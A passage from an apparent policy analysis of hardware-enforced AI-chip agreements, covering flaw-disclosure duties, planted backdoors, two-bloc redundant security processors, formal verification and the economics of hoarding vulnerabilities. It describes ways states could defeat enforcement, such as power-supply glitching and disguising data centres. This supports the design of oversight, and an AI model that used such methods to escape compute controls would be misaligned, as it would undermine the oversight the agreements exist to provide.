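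Gold Eagle's members include officials responsible for cyberattacks as well as cyberdefence. Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists the officials named in the order, including the director of the NSA, the secretary of defence and the heads of the Treasury and CISA. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that at launch the administration had not explained which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. By September, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley Rein, named the Treasury, CISA and the defence department as managers. There is no public sign that anyone has used a Gold Eagle report to build a cyberweapon, but a foreign government could not rule it out. An American company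 that reports a flaw also has to rely on these officials to keep repair work separate from espionage.

Security specialists have mostly raised other doubts. In TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*, Tyler Fordham of the security company Dark Wolf said a vast central database would be an inviting target for state-backed hackers. Joshua Copeland of the software company Crescendo warned that a flood of unverified reports would make things worse, and wanted minimum standards of evidence and independent technical checks. According to the article, one group of companies testing Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found 10,000 significant flaws in a month. In Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argued that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck. Federal agencies already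 miss deadlines on a list of more than 1,600 flaws that attackers are known to use, and a clearinghouse would not supply the engineers to fix them. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, found experts who thought the government's promises were overblown but expected some help with setting priorities.

### A duty written for enforcement software

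A treaty duty could use the European reporting deadlines but would need a different trigger. Members would have to report any flaw that lets anyone, including the chip's owner, break an agreed rule, even if there is no evidence that the flaw has been used. The duty should cover every part of the state, along with contractors and companies under its laws. It should also cover flaws that a state bought from a broker or received from an ally, because exempting them would create the easiest way around the duty. To keep weak reports from overwhelming the engineers, including any a member sends for that purpose, the finder would have to reproduce the flaw on a test device before the reporting period starts. The testing would have its own time limit.

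The duty should cover only the enforcement software, because few states would disclose the flaws they know of in commercial products to join an agreement about AI chips. This limit is clear only if the enforcement software shares little code with other products. If the guarantee processor used a common encryption library, an agency might be using a flaw in that library against foreign phones, and the duty would force the agency to disclose it. Designers could avoid much of this conflict by writing the sensitive parts from scratch, but fewer people would have tested the new code.

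The hardest choice is whether to tell all members about a flaw at the same time. If the joint body gives everyone the full details at once, no member gains a lead, but every member could use the flaw to escape enforcement until the patch is ready. If only the body's engineers know, fewer people hold the secret, but each member will wonder whether another government has heard it from one of its nationals on the staff. Withholding the details from one distrusted member, as the European rule allows, would be the worst option here, because the others would hold a usable flaw in chips that the excluded member also depends on.

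A member could tell the others that a flaw exists without giving the details. It would compute a hash of its full report, with a long random number added so that nobody can guess the contents by trial, and send the hash to all members. Once the member releases the report and the random number, anyone can check that the report is the same document and that it was written by the date the hash was sent. The deadlines below are illustrative.

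| Deadline | Reporting member | Joint body | Other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after confirming the flaw | Sends the hash and a short warning | Records the time | All receive the hash and warning together |
| 72 hours | Gives the full report to the repair team | Reproduces the flaw and starts on a patch | Receive advice on protection, without the method |
| When a patch is ready, or after 14 days at the latest | Accepts extra inspection until its chips run the patch | Releases the report and any patch | All receive both together |

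The period of partial secrecy has to end when the patch goes out for signature. Approvers can't responsibly sign code they have not read, and anyone who compares the new version with the old can usually work out what was wrong. The 14-day limit stops the body from keeping a flaw secret for longer, even if a government urges it to. Until the patch goes out, the reporting member is the only government that knows the method, so it gets the extra inspection. Leaving one government with that knowledge seems an acceptable risk, because a state that has just reported that it can break the rules is the easiest to watch.

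The repair team would still be a target for every member state's intelligence service. It would need a small staff who work on computers with no outside connection and have no duty to report to their governments. Even then, the joint body should assume that information will sometimes leak, and should delete the details of each flaw from its working files once the patch is in place.

### The problem of proof

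The main objection to a duty to disclose is that it would bind only honest members, because nobody can verify that a state is hiding no flaws. An inspector can count missile silos, but a flaw may exist only as a short file or in the memory of one engineer. States would not let inspectors search their intelligence agencies' computers, and a search that found nothing would prove little. Remote attestation can't show what a chip's owner knows about the chip's software.

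The objection is right about detection, and it defeats any treaty that relies on inspections to find hoards. It is weaker against a treaty that attaches consequences to hoards exposed in other ways, as some are. In 2016 and 2017, outsiders published tools belonging to the NSA and the CIA. The leaks embarrassed Washington but did not put it in breach of any agreement, because it had never promised to disclose flaws. Under a duty to disclose, the same files would be evidence of a violation. The duty would also let officials who objected to keeping a flaw secret cite a legal obligation as well as a judgement about risk, and some might report the breach to the joint body.

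Using a hidden flaw leaves more traces than just knowing about it. An exploited guarantee processor may produce false logs, so investigators would need other evidence, such as a data centre drawing more power than its declared work needs, or a model too capable for the computation its developer reported. Once another member reported the flaw, investigators would also know which records to re-examine. These methods would not catch a careful state that uses its exploit sparingly, so a treaty that depended on catching one would fail.

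### Penalties and late reports

Penalties that the chips enforce, such as a lower computing limit or a shorter licence, are the least useful against a state that can break out of them, because they have no force on an exploited machine until the patch is running. Members would have to rely mainly on measures outside the software, such as stopping chip deliveries or cutting off access to shared models. They could also suspend the offender's right to approve updates, but if they suspend one of five approvers and still require four signatures, any one of the remaining four could block a patch. They would therefore have to lower the threshold to three at the same time.

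Severe penalties also discourage disclosure. A government that has kept a flaw secret for two years, perhaps under a previous leadership, will go on hiding it if reporting it brings the same punishment as being caught. Under the European law, the mere act of notifying does not increase the notifier's liability, which is a sensible starting point. A treaty could go further by offering new members an amnesty, under which each discloses the flaws it already knows about without being asked how it learned of them or how long it has known.

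After that, competition law offers a better model than a permanent pardon. Authorities that pursue price-fixing cartels often let the first company to confess escape the fine, while later ones receive a reduction at most. If the treaty forgave only the first member to report a flaw, a member that found one would have reason to hurry, because it could not know whether another had found it too. The amnesty would have to lapse once the joint body opened an investigation into that flaw, and it should cover holding the flaw but not the benefits of using it. A member that had trained a model beyond the agreed limit could confess without punishment, but would give up a matching amount of computation in later years. A state that had stolen model weights could make no equivalent repayment, and would have little reason to come forward.

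Even a well-designed amnesty can be abused. A member could use a flaw while it was valuable and report it just before it expected someone else to, which would look the same as an honest late report. Reducing the amnesty with every year of delay would discourage this, but would also give the holders of the oldest flaws the least reason to report them. A member's incentive to report early also depends on how likely it thinks another member is to find the same flaw, so a state that expects no one else to find it will wait.

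## The case for software that stays safe when members hide flaws

If a duty to disclose can't reveal every hidden flaw, the remaining option is to assume that some members will hoard flaws and to build the system so that a hidden flaw is of little use. One flaw should not be enough to break the rules, and if somebody breaks them anyway, other checks should detect it.

Aarne and Petrie design for this situation by treating the participating states as the main attackers and expecting them to know how the safeguards work. They would publish even the procedures for overseeing chip production, because secrecy would mainly keep out independent experts who might spot a weakness.

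### Planted flaws

A state may know of a hidden flaw because its specialists found a mistake or because it planted the flaw itself. Anyone who searches hard enough can find a mistake. A state that plants a flaw, known as a backdoor, knows about it before anyone else and can sometimes design it so that nobody else can use it.

Dual_EC, a method of generating the random numbers from which computers make encryption keys, is suspected of containing a backdoor of this kind. The American standards institute NIST approved it in 2006, although nobody had explained the origin of the two fixed values it relied on. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose those values could have kept a secret number that made the output predictable. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done so, and NIST withdrew the method in 2014. The NSA has never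 confirmed it, and Aarne and Petrie treat the matter as speculation. Someone else may also take over a backdoor like this. In 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed that somebody had altered the code in its firewalls, and outside researchers found that the intruder had replaced one of the Dual_EC values.

Unexplained choices damage trust even when they are harmless. Aarne and Petrie also mention DES, an American encryption standard of the 1970s, which attracted similar suspicions because the NSA had secretly influenced its design. Cryptographers later found that its unexplained tables made DES stronger against a method of attack that was not public when it was designed, although the agency had also persuaded the designers to accept a shorter key.

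In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to answer questions about backdoors in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for exported chips to report their location, and claims that Nvidia could already track its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. The regulator published no technical proof, but Nvidia couldn't easily prove that a proprietary design had no backdoor. FlexHEG chips would openly have location checks and expiring licences, so Beijing would probably suspect any version that American companies designed alone.

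A manufacturer could also alter chips in the factory after everyone has approved the design. Aarne and Petrie propose on-site observers from each bloc, independent testing, random allocation of finished chips to customers, and close examination of perhaps one chip in a thousand. If a state added 1,000 doctored chips, there would be a 63 per cent chance that the sample included at least one. The chance falls to about 10 per cent for 100 chips and 0.1 per cent for a single chip. This is reasonable protection against a secret training run, which needs many chips, but almost none against model theft, which may need only one. Comparing chips with the approved design also can't reveal a mistake in the design itself.

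### Three ways to design a processor that rivals can trust

Aarne and Petrie doubt that an existing commercial security chip would be good enough, even if members reviewed it together, though starting with one may look like the cheapest and fastest route. Manufacturers tie such a chip's security functions to their other proprietary parts, design it to resist opponents less dangerous than a hostile state, and rush it to market, while most buyers can't judge how secure it is. Aarne and Petrie see more promise in open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which publish designs for security hardware. These projects have little money, but governments could easily fund them.

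Petrie and Aarne suggest checking such a chip by comparing the published design with physical scans of randomly selected chips. They also suggest running the rules on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture, so that all members can inspect the configuration. But a review that starts when the design is finished may still miss a subtle weakness that the designers put there.

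Rival states could also design the system together from scratch. Whoever proposed a feature would have to justify it against the alternatives, and the group would settle on choices that made no major participant suspicious. The group would not accept values like the ones in Dual_EC without an explanation. Aarne and Petrie think the tamper-proof enclosure may need joint design most, because hardware security is less mature than cryptography. Joint design protects less well against honest mistakes, since a group can agree on a choice for good reasons and still be wrong.

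Aarne and Petrie suggest that, if the members trust each other too little to work together, two blocs each build their own guarantee processor to the same specification. All data and instructions would pass through both, and the device could lock down whenever their outputs differed.

If a state uses a flaw in its own bloc's processor to get a forbidden workload approved, the rival bloc's processor, which lacks the flaw, still blocks the work. The outputs then differ and the device locks down. To succeed, the state also needs a flaw in the rival's processor, and both processors must give the same wrong answer at the same moment. A backdoor that a bloc plants in its own processor fails for the same reason. The state can't quietly test a single flaw on a working device either, because each attempt would stop the chip. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device if they believed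 the blocs would not collude.

The same arrangement makes sabotage easier, because anyone who can exploit a flaw in just one processor can force a disagreement and stop the chip. Petrie and Aarne note this risk and describe a version with three processors from different manufacturers, in which the majority decides.

Suppose a state has a one in ten chance of finding a usable flaw in any given processor, and that the flaws are unrelated. If two processors must agree, the state has a 1 per cent chance of finding flaws in both, which it needs to break the rules, and an 18 per cent chance of finding a flaw in just one, which only lets it force a lockdown. With three processors and two-out-of-three voting, its chance of breaking the rules rises to 2.8 per cent, but a single flaw can no longer stop the chip. The members would also need a third manufacturer that both blocs regarded as neutral.

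Aarne and Petrie expect the duplication to be affordable. They suggest that the proposal could survive if the security measures cost 10 per cent of the AI chip's price instead of 5. They guess that AI developers would tolerate an extra 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent with high-level support. A two-bloc design would therefore need the backing of political leaders. These figures are rough guesses. The design would also be harder to update, because any change to the rules would have to take effect in both processors at once, or they would disagree and lock down.

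Two processors also still leave a shared part, because both blocs must trust the enclosure that protects the mechanism comparing the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc, or having each bloc build the enclosures for its rival's chips. They reject the second idea for the guarantee processor, because a bloc could plant a flaw in the licence system and use it to restrict its rival. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably defeat today's best enclosures.

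### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

The two-bloc design works best if a flaw in one processor does not make a matching flaw in the other more likely. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each worked from the same specification to write a program for a simplified missile-defence system. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

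Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 126 that their individual failure rates would predict if the failures were unrelated. About half of all the faults involved more than one program.

The figures for the two universities offer a rough model of two blocs. Of the 162 possible pairs of one Virginia program and one Irvine program, 126 never failed on the same input and 36 did at least once. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them too.

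Most of these pairs would protect against accidents clearly better than a single program. But a state attacking the system would choose its inputs deliberately. It needs only one input that gets past both processors, and it can spend years looking for it, so the relevant figure is the 36 pairs, more than a fifth of the total, that shared any weakness. The share for chips could be different, because the students' programs were short and the experiment measured accidental errors in one small problem.

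The causes of the shared faults are more likely to carry over to enforcement software. The program had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line, which happens if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson blamed misconceptions of this kind rather than the specification, which had already been used by other researchers and corrected. Engineers from two blocs could work entirely separately and still make the same mistakes on the difficult parts.

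Supporters of multi-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis, attacked the experiment as careless. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA-led group had tested 20 programs from four universities and reached the same conclusion. One critic also argued that a system fails only if its programs give similar wrong answers at the same time, and they replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too. The critic's definition fits a two-bloc device if the aim is only to stop cheating, because a lockdown keeps the rules intact. But an honest owner whose chips have stopped would consider the device to have failed, as Knight and Leveson would. And if the processors only decide whether to allow or block a workload, two that are wrong about the same workload will agree, even if they made different mistakes.

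Some systems already stop when two programs disagree. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper describes the Airbus A310, which disconnects the system controlling its slats and flaps if the outputs of two programs differ by too much, and Swedish railway signals, which turn red when their programs disagree. Pilots can land without that system, and trains can wait. A state that loses its AI chips during a crisis may have no such fallback, and a rival may have caused the disagreement to make it lose them.

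Today both blocs would probably use AI to write much of the firmware. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile-defence experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, using models from both American and Chinese companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many programs confused the circle that passes through three points with the smallest circle that contains them.

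Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and let the majority decide, average failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting removed errors that only one program in a group made, but could not remove errors that two of them shared.

Using different AI models to write separate versions of a program only partly protects against shared flaws. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. The benefit was smaller when one model wrote all the programs. Two blocs that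 relied on the same popular model would lose much of the protection that separate versions are meant to provide.

These experiments measured wrong answers to ordinary inputs, whereas hoarding concerns weaknesses an attacker can exploit. The evidence on security flaws is similar. *Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), a survey, describes a study of 11 operating systems over 15 years, which found that many flaws affected more than one system but fewer affected several at once. Another survey, *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014), cites an analysis of 6,000 vulnerabilities published in 2007, which concluded that the natural variety of commercial software helps systems resist attack. But products from competing companies have more room to differ than two processors whose outputs must match.

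Matching the programs' results is also difficult, because two correct programs can differ slightly if they do the same sums in a different order. Knight and Leveson therefore gave all their students one shared function for comparing numbers. Two-bloc processors would also need detailed common rules, or harmless differences would stop the chips. But the more closely a specification dictates how the work is done, the more alike the programs become. Designers could ease this conflict by comparing only final decisions and letting each bloc choose its own methods.

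### Proving that the code is correct

Testing will not establish how often the two processors share a flaw. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming that failures are independent at the very high reliability life-critical systems need. Formal verification avoids the problem by proving mathematically that code meets its specification.

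Engineers first write down exactly what the program must do. For the firmware check, this might be that a device accepts a file only if at least k different listed signers have signed it. They then prove that the code meets this requirement for every possible input, whereas even careful testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. A computer checks each step of the proof.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Aarne and Petrie name it as a possible part of a trusted design. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) reports that seL4's proofs cover the binary code the processor runs, and show that the kernel can stop programs from reading or changing data without permission or blocking one another's access to the machine. The proof that data stays secret excludes timing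 channels, which let a program infer information from how long an operation takes.

*HYDRA* (2017), a proposal for remote attestation based on seL4, lists the proof's other assumptions. The start-up code and some low-level assembly code must be correct. Devices that can write directly to memory must be trustworthy or switched off. The hardware must work as documented and must not have been tampered with.

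Most users can accept the last assumption because they do not want to attack their own machines. Under an AI agreement, the owner is the suspected cheat and holds the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe physical attacks in which disturbing a device's power supply makes it accept firmware without a valid signature, even though the code that checks signatures is correct. A proof therefore protects more against flaws that a state could exploit remotely or across a whole fleet than against tampering with individual chips.

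A proof also cannot catch a mistake in the agreed rules. If the method of counting computation overlooked one kind of work, two rival processors with perfect proofs would both enforce the mistaken rule exactly as written.

Security proofs suit small systems that rarely change. *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures* (2023) reports that proving the security of a complex commercial enclave such as Intel's SGX is infeasible, and that changes to its architecture would invalidate the proof. The guarantee processor's small size makes a proof easier, but engineers would have to check every patch against the proof, and in an emergency they might have to release a patch before finishing the check.

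Formal verification looks more worthwhile now that AI can search code for mistakes. MeriTalk reported in October 2026 that Jay Gazlay, who oversees vulnerability management at CISA, told a conference that the software he had seen without formal verification had "a tremendous number of vulnerabilities". That is his impression rather than a measurement, but if he is right, a two-bloc design without proofs might delay a capable state only until it finds a second flaw.

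### Checks outside the chip

Some researchers would not rely on the chips alone to verify an agreement. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describe six largely independent layers of verification. Two use devices outside the AI chip: taps on the network between chips, which is where they place flexHEG, and sensors that measure things like power use. A third uses security features inside the chip. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

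Baker and colleagues want the system to work even against states determined to hide violations, and they think each complete layer could verify compliance on its own. But they expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that depend on people need less preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. The scheme covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, so it could expose a secret training run but might miss the theft of a model.

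Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also treat well-resourced states as the main threat. They argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras, or rerun samples of declared work in a data centre that all sides trust, although Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order".

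Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, compare overlapping checks to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. They also describe ways to evade their methods, such as hiding a data centre inside a power station to disguise its electricity use.

The comparison depends on the holes being in different places, as does the two-bloc design. If three checks each miss half of all violations, one violation in eight gets past all three when the misses are independent, but half get past when the same preparations defeat every check. A flaw in the guarantee processor does not change a reading on a power meter, so these layers should share fewer weaknesses than two programs written to one specification. Whistleblowing and interviews are less independent, because a government that can frighten its engineers into silence defeats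 both.

Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to provide another check. The agencies would look for secret data centres in satellite images, investigate front companies, watch for AI researchers who suddenly change their habits, and try to penetrate rival services. Aarne and Petrie think the agencies would probably report violations to the international body, as they do with nuclear weapons technology.

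One of their examples is less reassuring than it looks. In 2007 Israel bombed what it believed was a secret nuclear reactor in Syria, and the United States briefed the International Atomic Energy Agency only the following year. A government that finds a serious violation may prefer to act first and inform the common institution later.

An agency's incentive to report a discovery also depends on what it finds. A secret data centre in a rival state is of no use to the agency that finds it, so reporting it has little downside beyond the risk to sources. An agency that reports an exploit found in a rival's files might also expose its source, and it would give up a way for its own country to evade the rules. If it kept quiet, both states could use the flaw.

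## How long a hidden flaw stays secret and when hiding it pays

The three views differ first on rediscovery, the independent finding of the same flaw by a second party. Defenders of retention expect it to be rare enough that a careful agency can keep a flaw to itself. Advocates of disclosure expect someone else to find the flaw soon. Designers who plan for hoarding can work with either answer, but if rediscovery is rare, a hidden flaw may survive for years, and their other safeguards must hold for as long.

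Two American teams published measurements in 2017 of how long hidden flaws stay secret, and their results differed. Both studied ordinary software, and their data end before AI systems could search code well, so their figures are not a forecast for AI chips.

### RAND's collection of working exploits

For their RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) had rare access to records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, held by a private research group they call BUSBY. For most of the exploits, they knew when the group had found the flaw, when the exploit first worked, and when the flaw became public, if it had. They thought the collection fairly representative of what a capable state might hold.

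Many of the flaws were still secret when the data ended in March 2016, so averaging only the completed lifetimes would have given too short a figure. Ablon and Bogart used a method from medical research, where some patients are still alive when a trial ends, and counted each flaw for as long as they could observe it. They applied this to the 127 exploits with usable dates and estimated the unfinished lifetimes by fitting a curve that assumes the same risk of discovery every year.

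The flaws stayed secret for an estimated 6.9 years on average, with an uncertainty range of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter became public within 1.51 years and half within 5.07 years, while another quarter stayed secret for more than 9.53 years. Neither the type of mistake, the platform nor whether the source code was open predicted which flaws would last, though the sample may have been too small to show a link.

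To estimate the yearly rate, Ablon and Bogart imagined an owner who, every 365 days, discards the flaws that have become public. In the median year the owner would discard 5.76 per cent of the collection. Discarding them every 90 days gave 0.87 per cent, and doing so once after 14 years gave about 40 per cent. The yearly figure varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points, which is larger than the median.

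If the risk of exposure is the same every year and a flaw lasts 6.9 years on average, about 13.5 per cent of flaws should become public each year, more than twice the reported 5.76 per cent. Part of the gap probably comes from what Ablon and Bogart counted. Their yearly rate is a share of a collection that included flaws of uncertain status and flaws that vendors had unknowingly removed, while their survival curve left out both groups. The yearly rate is also a median, so years in which unusually many flaws became public have little effect on it. People who quote 5.7 per cent as a flaw's yearly chance of exposure are therefore using the more reassuring of two results from the same data.

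Ablon and Bogart did not think their results settled whether to stockpile flaws. Different finders rarely found the same flaw, which could mean that flaws are so plentiful that fixing one barely protects anyone, or that they are so hard to find that a rival is unlikely to find the same one. Either would support keeping them secret. But finders did sometimes find the same flaw, so a reader who fears the worst outcome could still conclude that a state should disclose.

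### A higher count from bug trackers

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 reports of serious flaws in four products and found that at least two parties had independently reported 340 of the flaws, or 12.7 per cent. The rate was 21.9 per cent for Android, 14.0 per cent for Firefox, 10.8 per cent for Chrome and 3.5 per cent (two of 57) for the encryption library OpenSSL.

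These figures come from the revised edition of October 2017. The first edition, published three months earlier, had higher figures that many accounts still repeat. In that edition, according to the computer security news site Naked Security, 15 to 20 per cent of flaws were found again by other people within a year. Herr and colleagues also suggested in it that rediscovery of flaws held by the American government might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They then found that many of the duplicate reports of Chrome flaws came from Google's automatic testing system reporting a flaw twice, or from one person reporting it twice. They removed those duplicates and dropped the estimate about government flaws.

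Several things explain why their rate is higher than RAND's:

- BUSBY selected flaws that would make reliable exploits, while bug trackers collect every serious flaw that anyone reports, including many that are easy to find.
- RAND measured how often a privately held flaw became public. Herr and colleagues measured how often any two parties reported the same flaw, whatever their skill.
- About 60 per cent of RAND's flaws were in closed products, mostly Microsoft's, while the bug trackers covered open-source software that anyone can read.

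The bug trackers also miss later rediscoveries, because people have little reason to report a flaw again once the vendor has issued a patch. Herr and colleagues could therefore see only the rediscoveries between the first report and the patch. More than 60 per cent of those they recorded in Chrome and Android came within a month. The records miss some cases even inside that period. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other, but OpenSSL's list credits only one. The true yearly rate for flaws of this kind is probably above 12.7 per cent.

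Neither team measured how often an adversary finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret. A state in an AI agreement would most want to know this, but nobody can count such cases directly. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that RAND counted flaws becoming public, while critics of secrecy worry about the cases that stay hidden.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model could find and exploit flaws on its own. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, then recorded a rise in published flaws of high or critical severity to more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. That record was 440 to 490, depending on later corrections to the data, so the new level is above 1,500 a month. These counts leave out flaws that have been found but not published. Anthropic claims that Project Glasswing, its programme for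 searching important software with the model, has alone found more than 10,000 high- and critical-severity flaws. Epoch AI (2026) warns that part of the rise may come from more people taking an interest in finding flaws.

Google counts flaws that attackers used before a patch existed. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) found 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023, and thought the number was settling down. Those years came before the April announcement. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws, and which types they find.

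None of these figures measures the rediscovery rate, which is how often different searchers find the same flaw. That rate matters because if software contains millions of flaws, a thousand new searchers could each find different ones, and a hidden flaw would be nearly as likely to stay secret as before. The evidence that searchers find the same flaws is a handful of cases. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes three of them.

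Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a critical flaw in April 2026 that let customers of an online shop pay nothing, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. A staff member who sorts such reports told him that once somebody finds a flaw with an AI tool, nearly identical reports arrive within days. Anand asked how many other people had found it and kept quiet. He probably chose the case because it was extreme, and such a flaw is easier to spot than one in a security processor.

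The other two cases concern Linux, the open-source operating system that runs much of the internet. In late April a team called Xint Code published a flaw that gave attackers full control of almost any Linux machine, in versions going back to 2017. An AI scan had found it in an hour. A week later Hyunwoo Kim, another researcher, disclosed a second serious flaw. He had agreed a five-day embargo, a period of secrecy in which the organisations that distribute Linux could prepare patches together. It lasted a few hours, because other people had independently found the same class of flaw and published it. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

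Whether a flaw is embargoed for five days or hoarded for five years, keeping it secret depends on nobody else finding it. Kim's secret was limited to a group with good reason to keep it, and it still came out almost at once. A state that hides a flaw is more disciplined than a group of software volunteers, but discipline can't stop an outsider from finding the flaw independently.

The flaw that Xint Code found had been in public code for about nine years. A government that found it in 2018 could have concluded in 2025, after seven years of secrecy, that rediscovery was very unlikely. Then the tools improved, and an hour's search was enough to find it. The 2017 studies treat the rate of rediscovery as low and steady, but each better AI model can raise the risk for every old flaw at once, so a long history of secrecy is poor evidence that a flaw will stay secret for another year.

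### When hiding pays

If the chance that a rival finds the flaw in any given year is a constant *r*, the chance that no rival has found it after five years is (1 − *r*)⁵.

Suppose the finder gains *G* if the flaw stays exclusive for the year, loses *L* if a rival finds and uses it, and gets zero from disclosing it. Hiding the flaw for a year is then better on average than disclosing it when (1 − *r*) × *G* is greater than *r* × *L*, or equivalently when *L* is less than (1 − *r*)/*r* times *G*.

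| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Where the figure comes from | Still exclusive after five years | Hiding pays in year one if the loss is under | In year five, if under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | RAND's yearly median | 75% | 16.5 × the gain | 2.9 × the gain |
| 13.5% | RAND's average life of 6.9 years | 48% | 6.4 × | 0.94 × |
| 20% | Top of the range in the 2017 first edition | 33% | 4 × | 0.49 × |
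| 50% | Illustration | 3% | 1 × | 0.03 × |
| 90% | Illustration, for strong AI searchers | 0.001% | 0.11 × | almost never |

The last column applies when a rival that finds the flaw keeps quiet. The holder can't tell whether a rival has found it, and the chance that one has grows every year. If a rival has a 20 per cent chance of finding it each year, a flaw that was worth hiding at first, with a loss three times the gain, is no longer worth hiding by the fifth year, even though the holder has seen nothing change. A yearly review like the American one can't correct for this unless the reviewers add up the risk from earlier years.

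The calculation leaves out a good deal. It assumes a single rival that will use the flaw if it finds it, a finder that cares only about the average result, and no thief or leaker. Changing these assumptions moves the answer a long way:

- With four rivals, each with a separate 5.7 per cent chance, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 21 per cent, and the 16.5 in the first row falls to 3.8.
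- If there is also a 10 per cent chance that a single rival had the flaw before the finder did, the 16.5 falls to 5.6.
- If half of the rivals that find the flaw would report it, the finder loses its secret in those cases but suffers no attack. At 20 per cent the limit doubles, from 4 times the gain to 8.

Keeping an exploit working also costs money, which reduces the gain from hiding the flaw. RAND estimated that maintaining at least five working cyber weapons in one programme would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years. It attributed the wide range to uncertainty about how long flaws last and how complex the weapons are.

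For enforcement software, the gain from hiding a flaw and the loss if a rival finds it are often of the same kind. A member that means to cheat gains by training a model above the agreed ceiling, and loses if its rival does so. If it values these about equally, hiding the flaw is worthwhile only when the chance of rediscovery is below 50 per cent a year. That condition was easy to meet by the standards of 2017 but may be hard to meet now. A member that means to comply gains much less from the flaw and loses just as much if a rival uses it. If its loss is ten times its gain, it should disclose the flaw whenever the yearly chance of rediscovery is above about 9 per cent.

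### The rate for a small program that every member reads

The figures in the table come from browsers, phones and Windows, so a member would have to guess how far enforcement software differs. There are good reasons to expect a higher rate. The firmware of a guarantee processor would be short, and every member's specialists would read it for the same purpose, concentrating on the same few places, such as the signature check and the counting of operations. Many would probably use similar AI models, which find similar mistakes.

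There are also reasons to expect a lower rediscovery rate. A 2015 simulation that both 2017 studies cite put the rate at 9 per cent in immature software and below 1 per cent in hardened code. Repeated audits remove the easy flaws, so any that remain have already been missed by many reviewers. Formal proofs would remove more. Fewer people would search enforcement software for flaws than search Chrome, whose maker pays for reports. A flaw that a state planted, and that works only with a secret number, might have a rate close to zero.

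So the rate would probably start high and fall as the members cleaned up the code, then jump whenever a better AI searcher appeared. Francis deSouza of Google Cloud expects something similar for software in general. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026), he argues that developers will eventually use these models while writing code, which will make it harder to exploit than ever, but that the transition is dangerous. Enforcement software has an advantage because nobody has deployed it yet, so members could run the best available models over the code before the first chip ships and again before each update.

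Unequal access to those models would undo some of the benefit. Mythos Preview, for example, was an internal model when Anthropic announced it. If one member's companies have a stronger model than anyone else's, that member can find flaws its rivals can't, and only it will know about them for about as long as the lead lasts. Giving every member's auditors the same model for this one job would shorten that period, although states may hesitate to share a tool that can also find flaws in other software.

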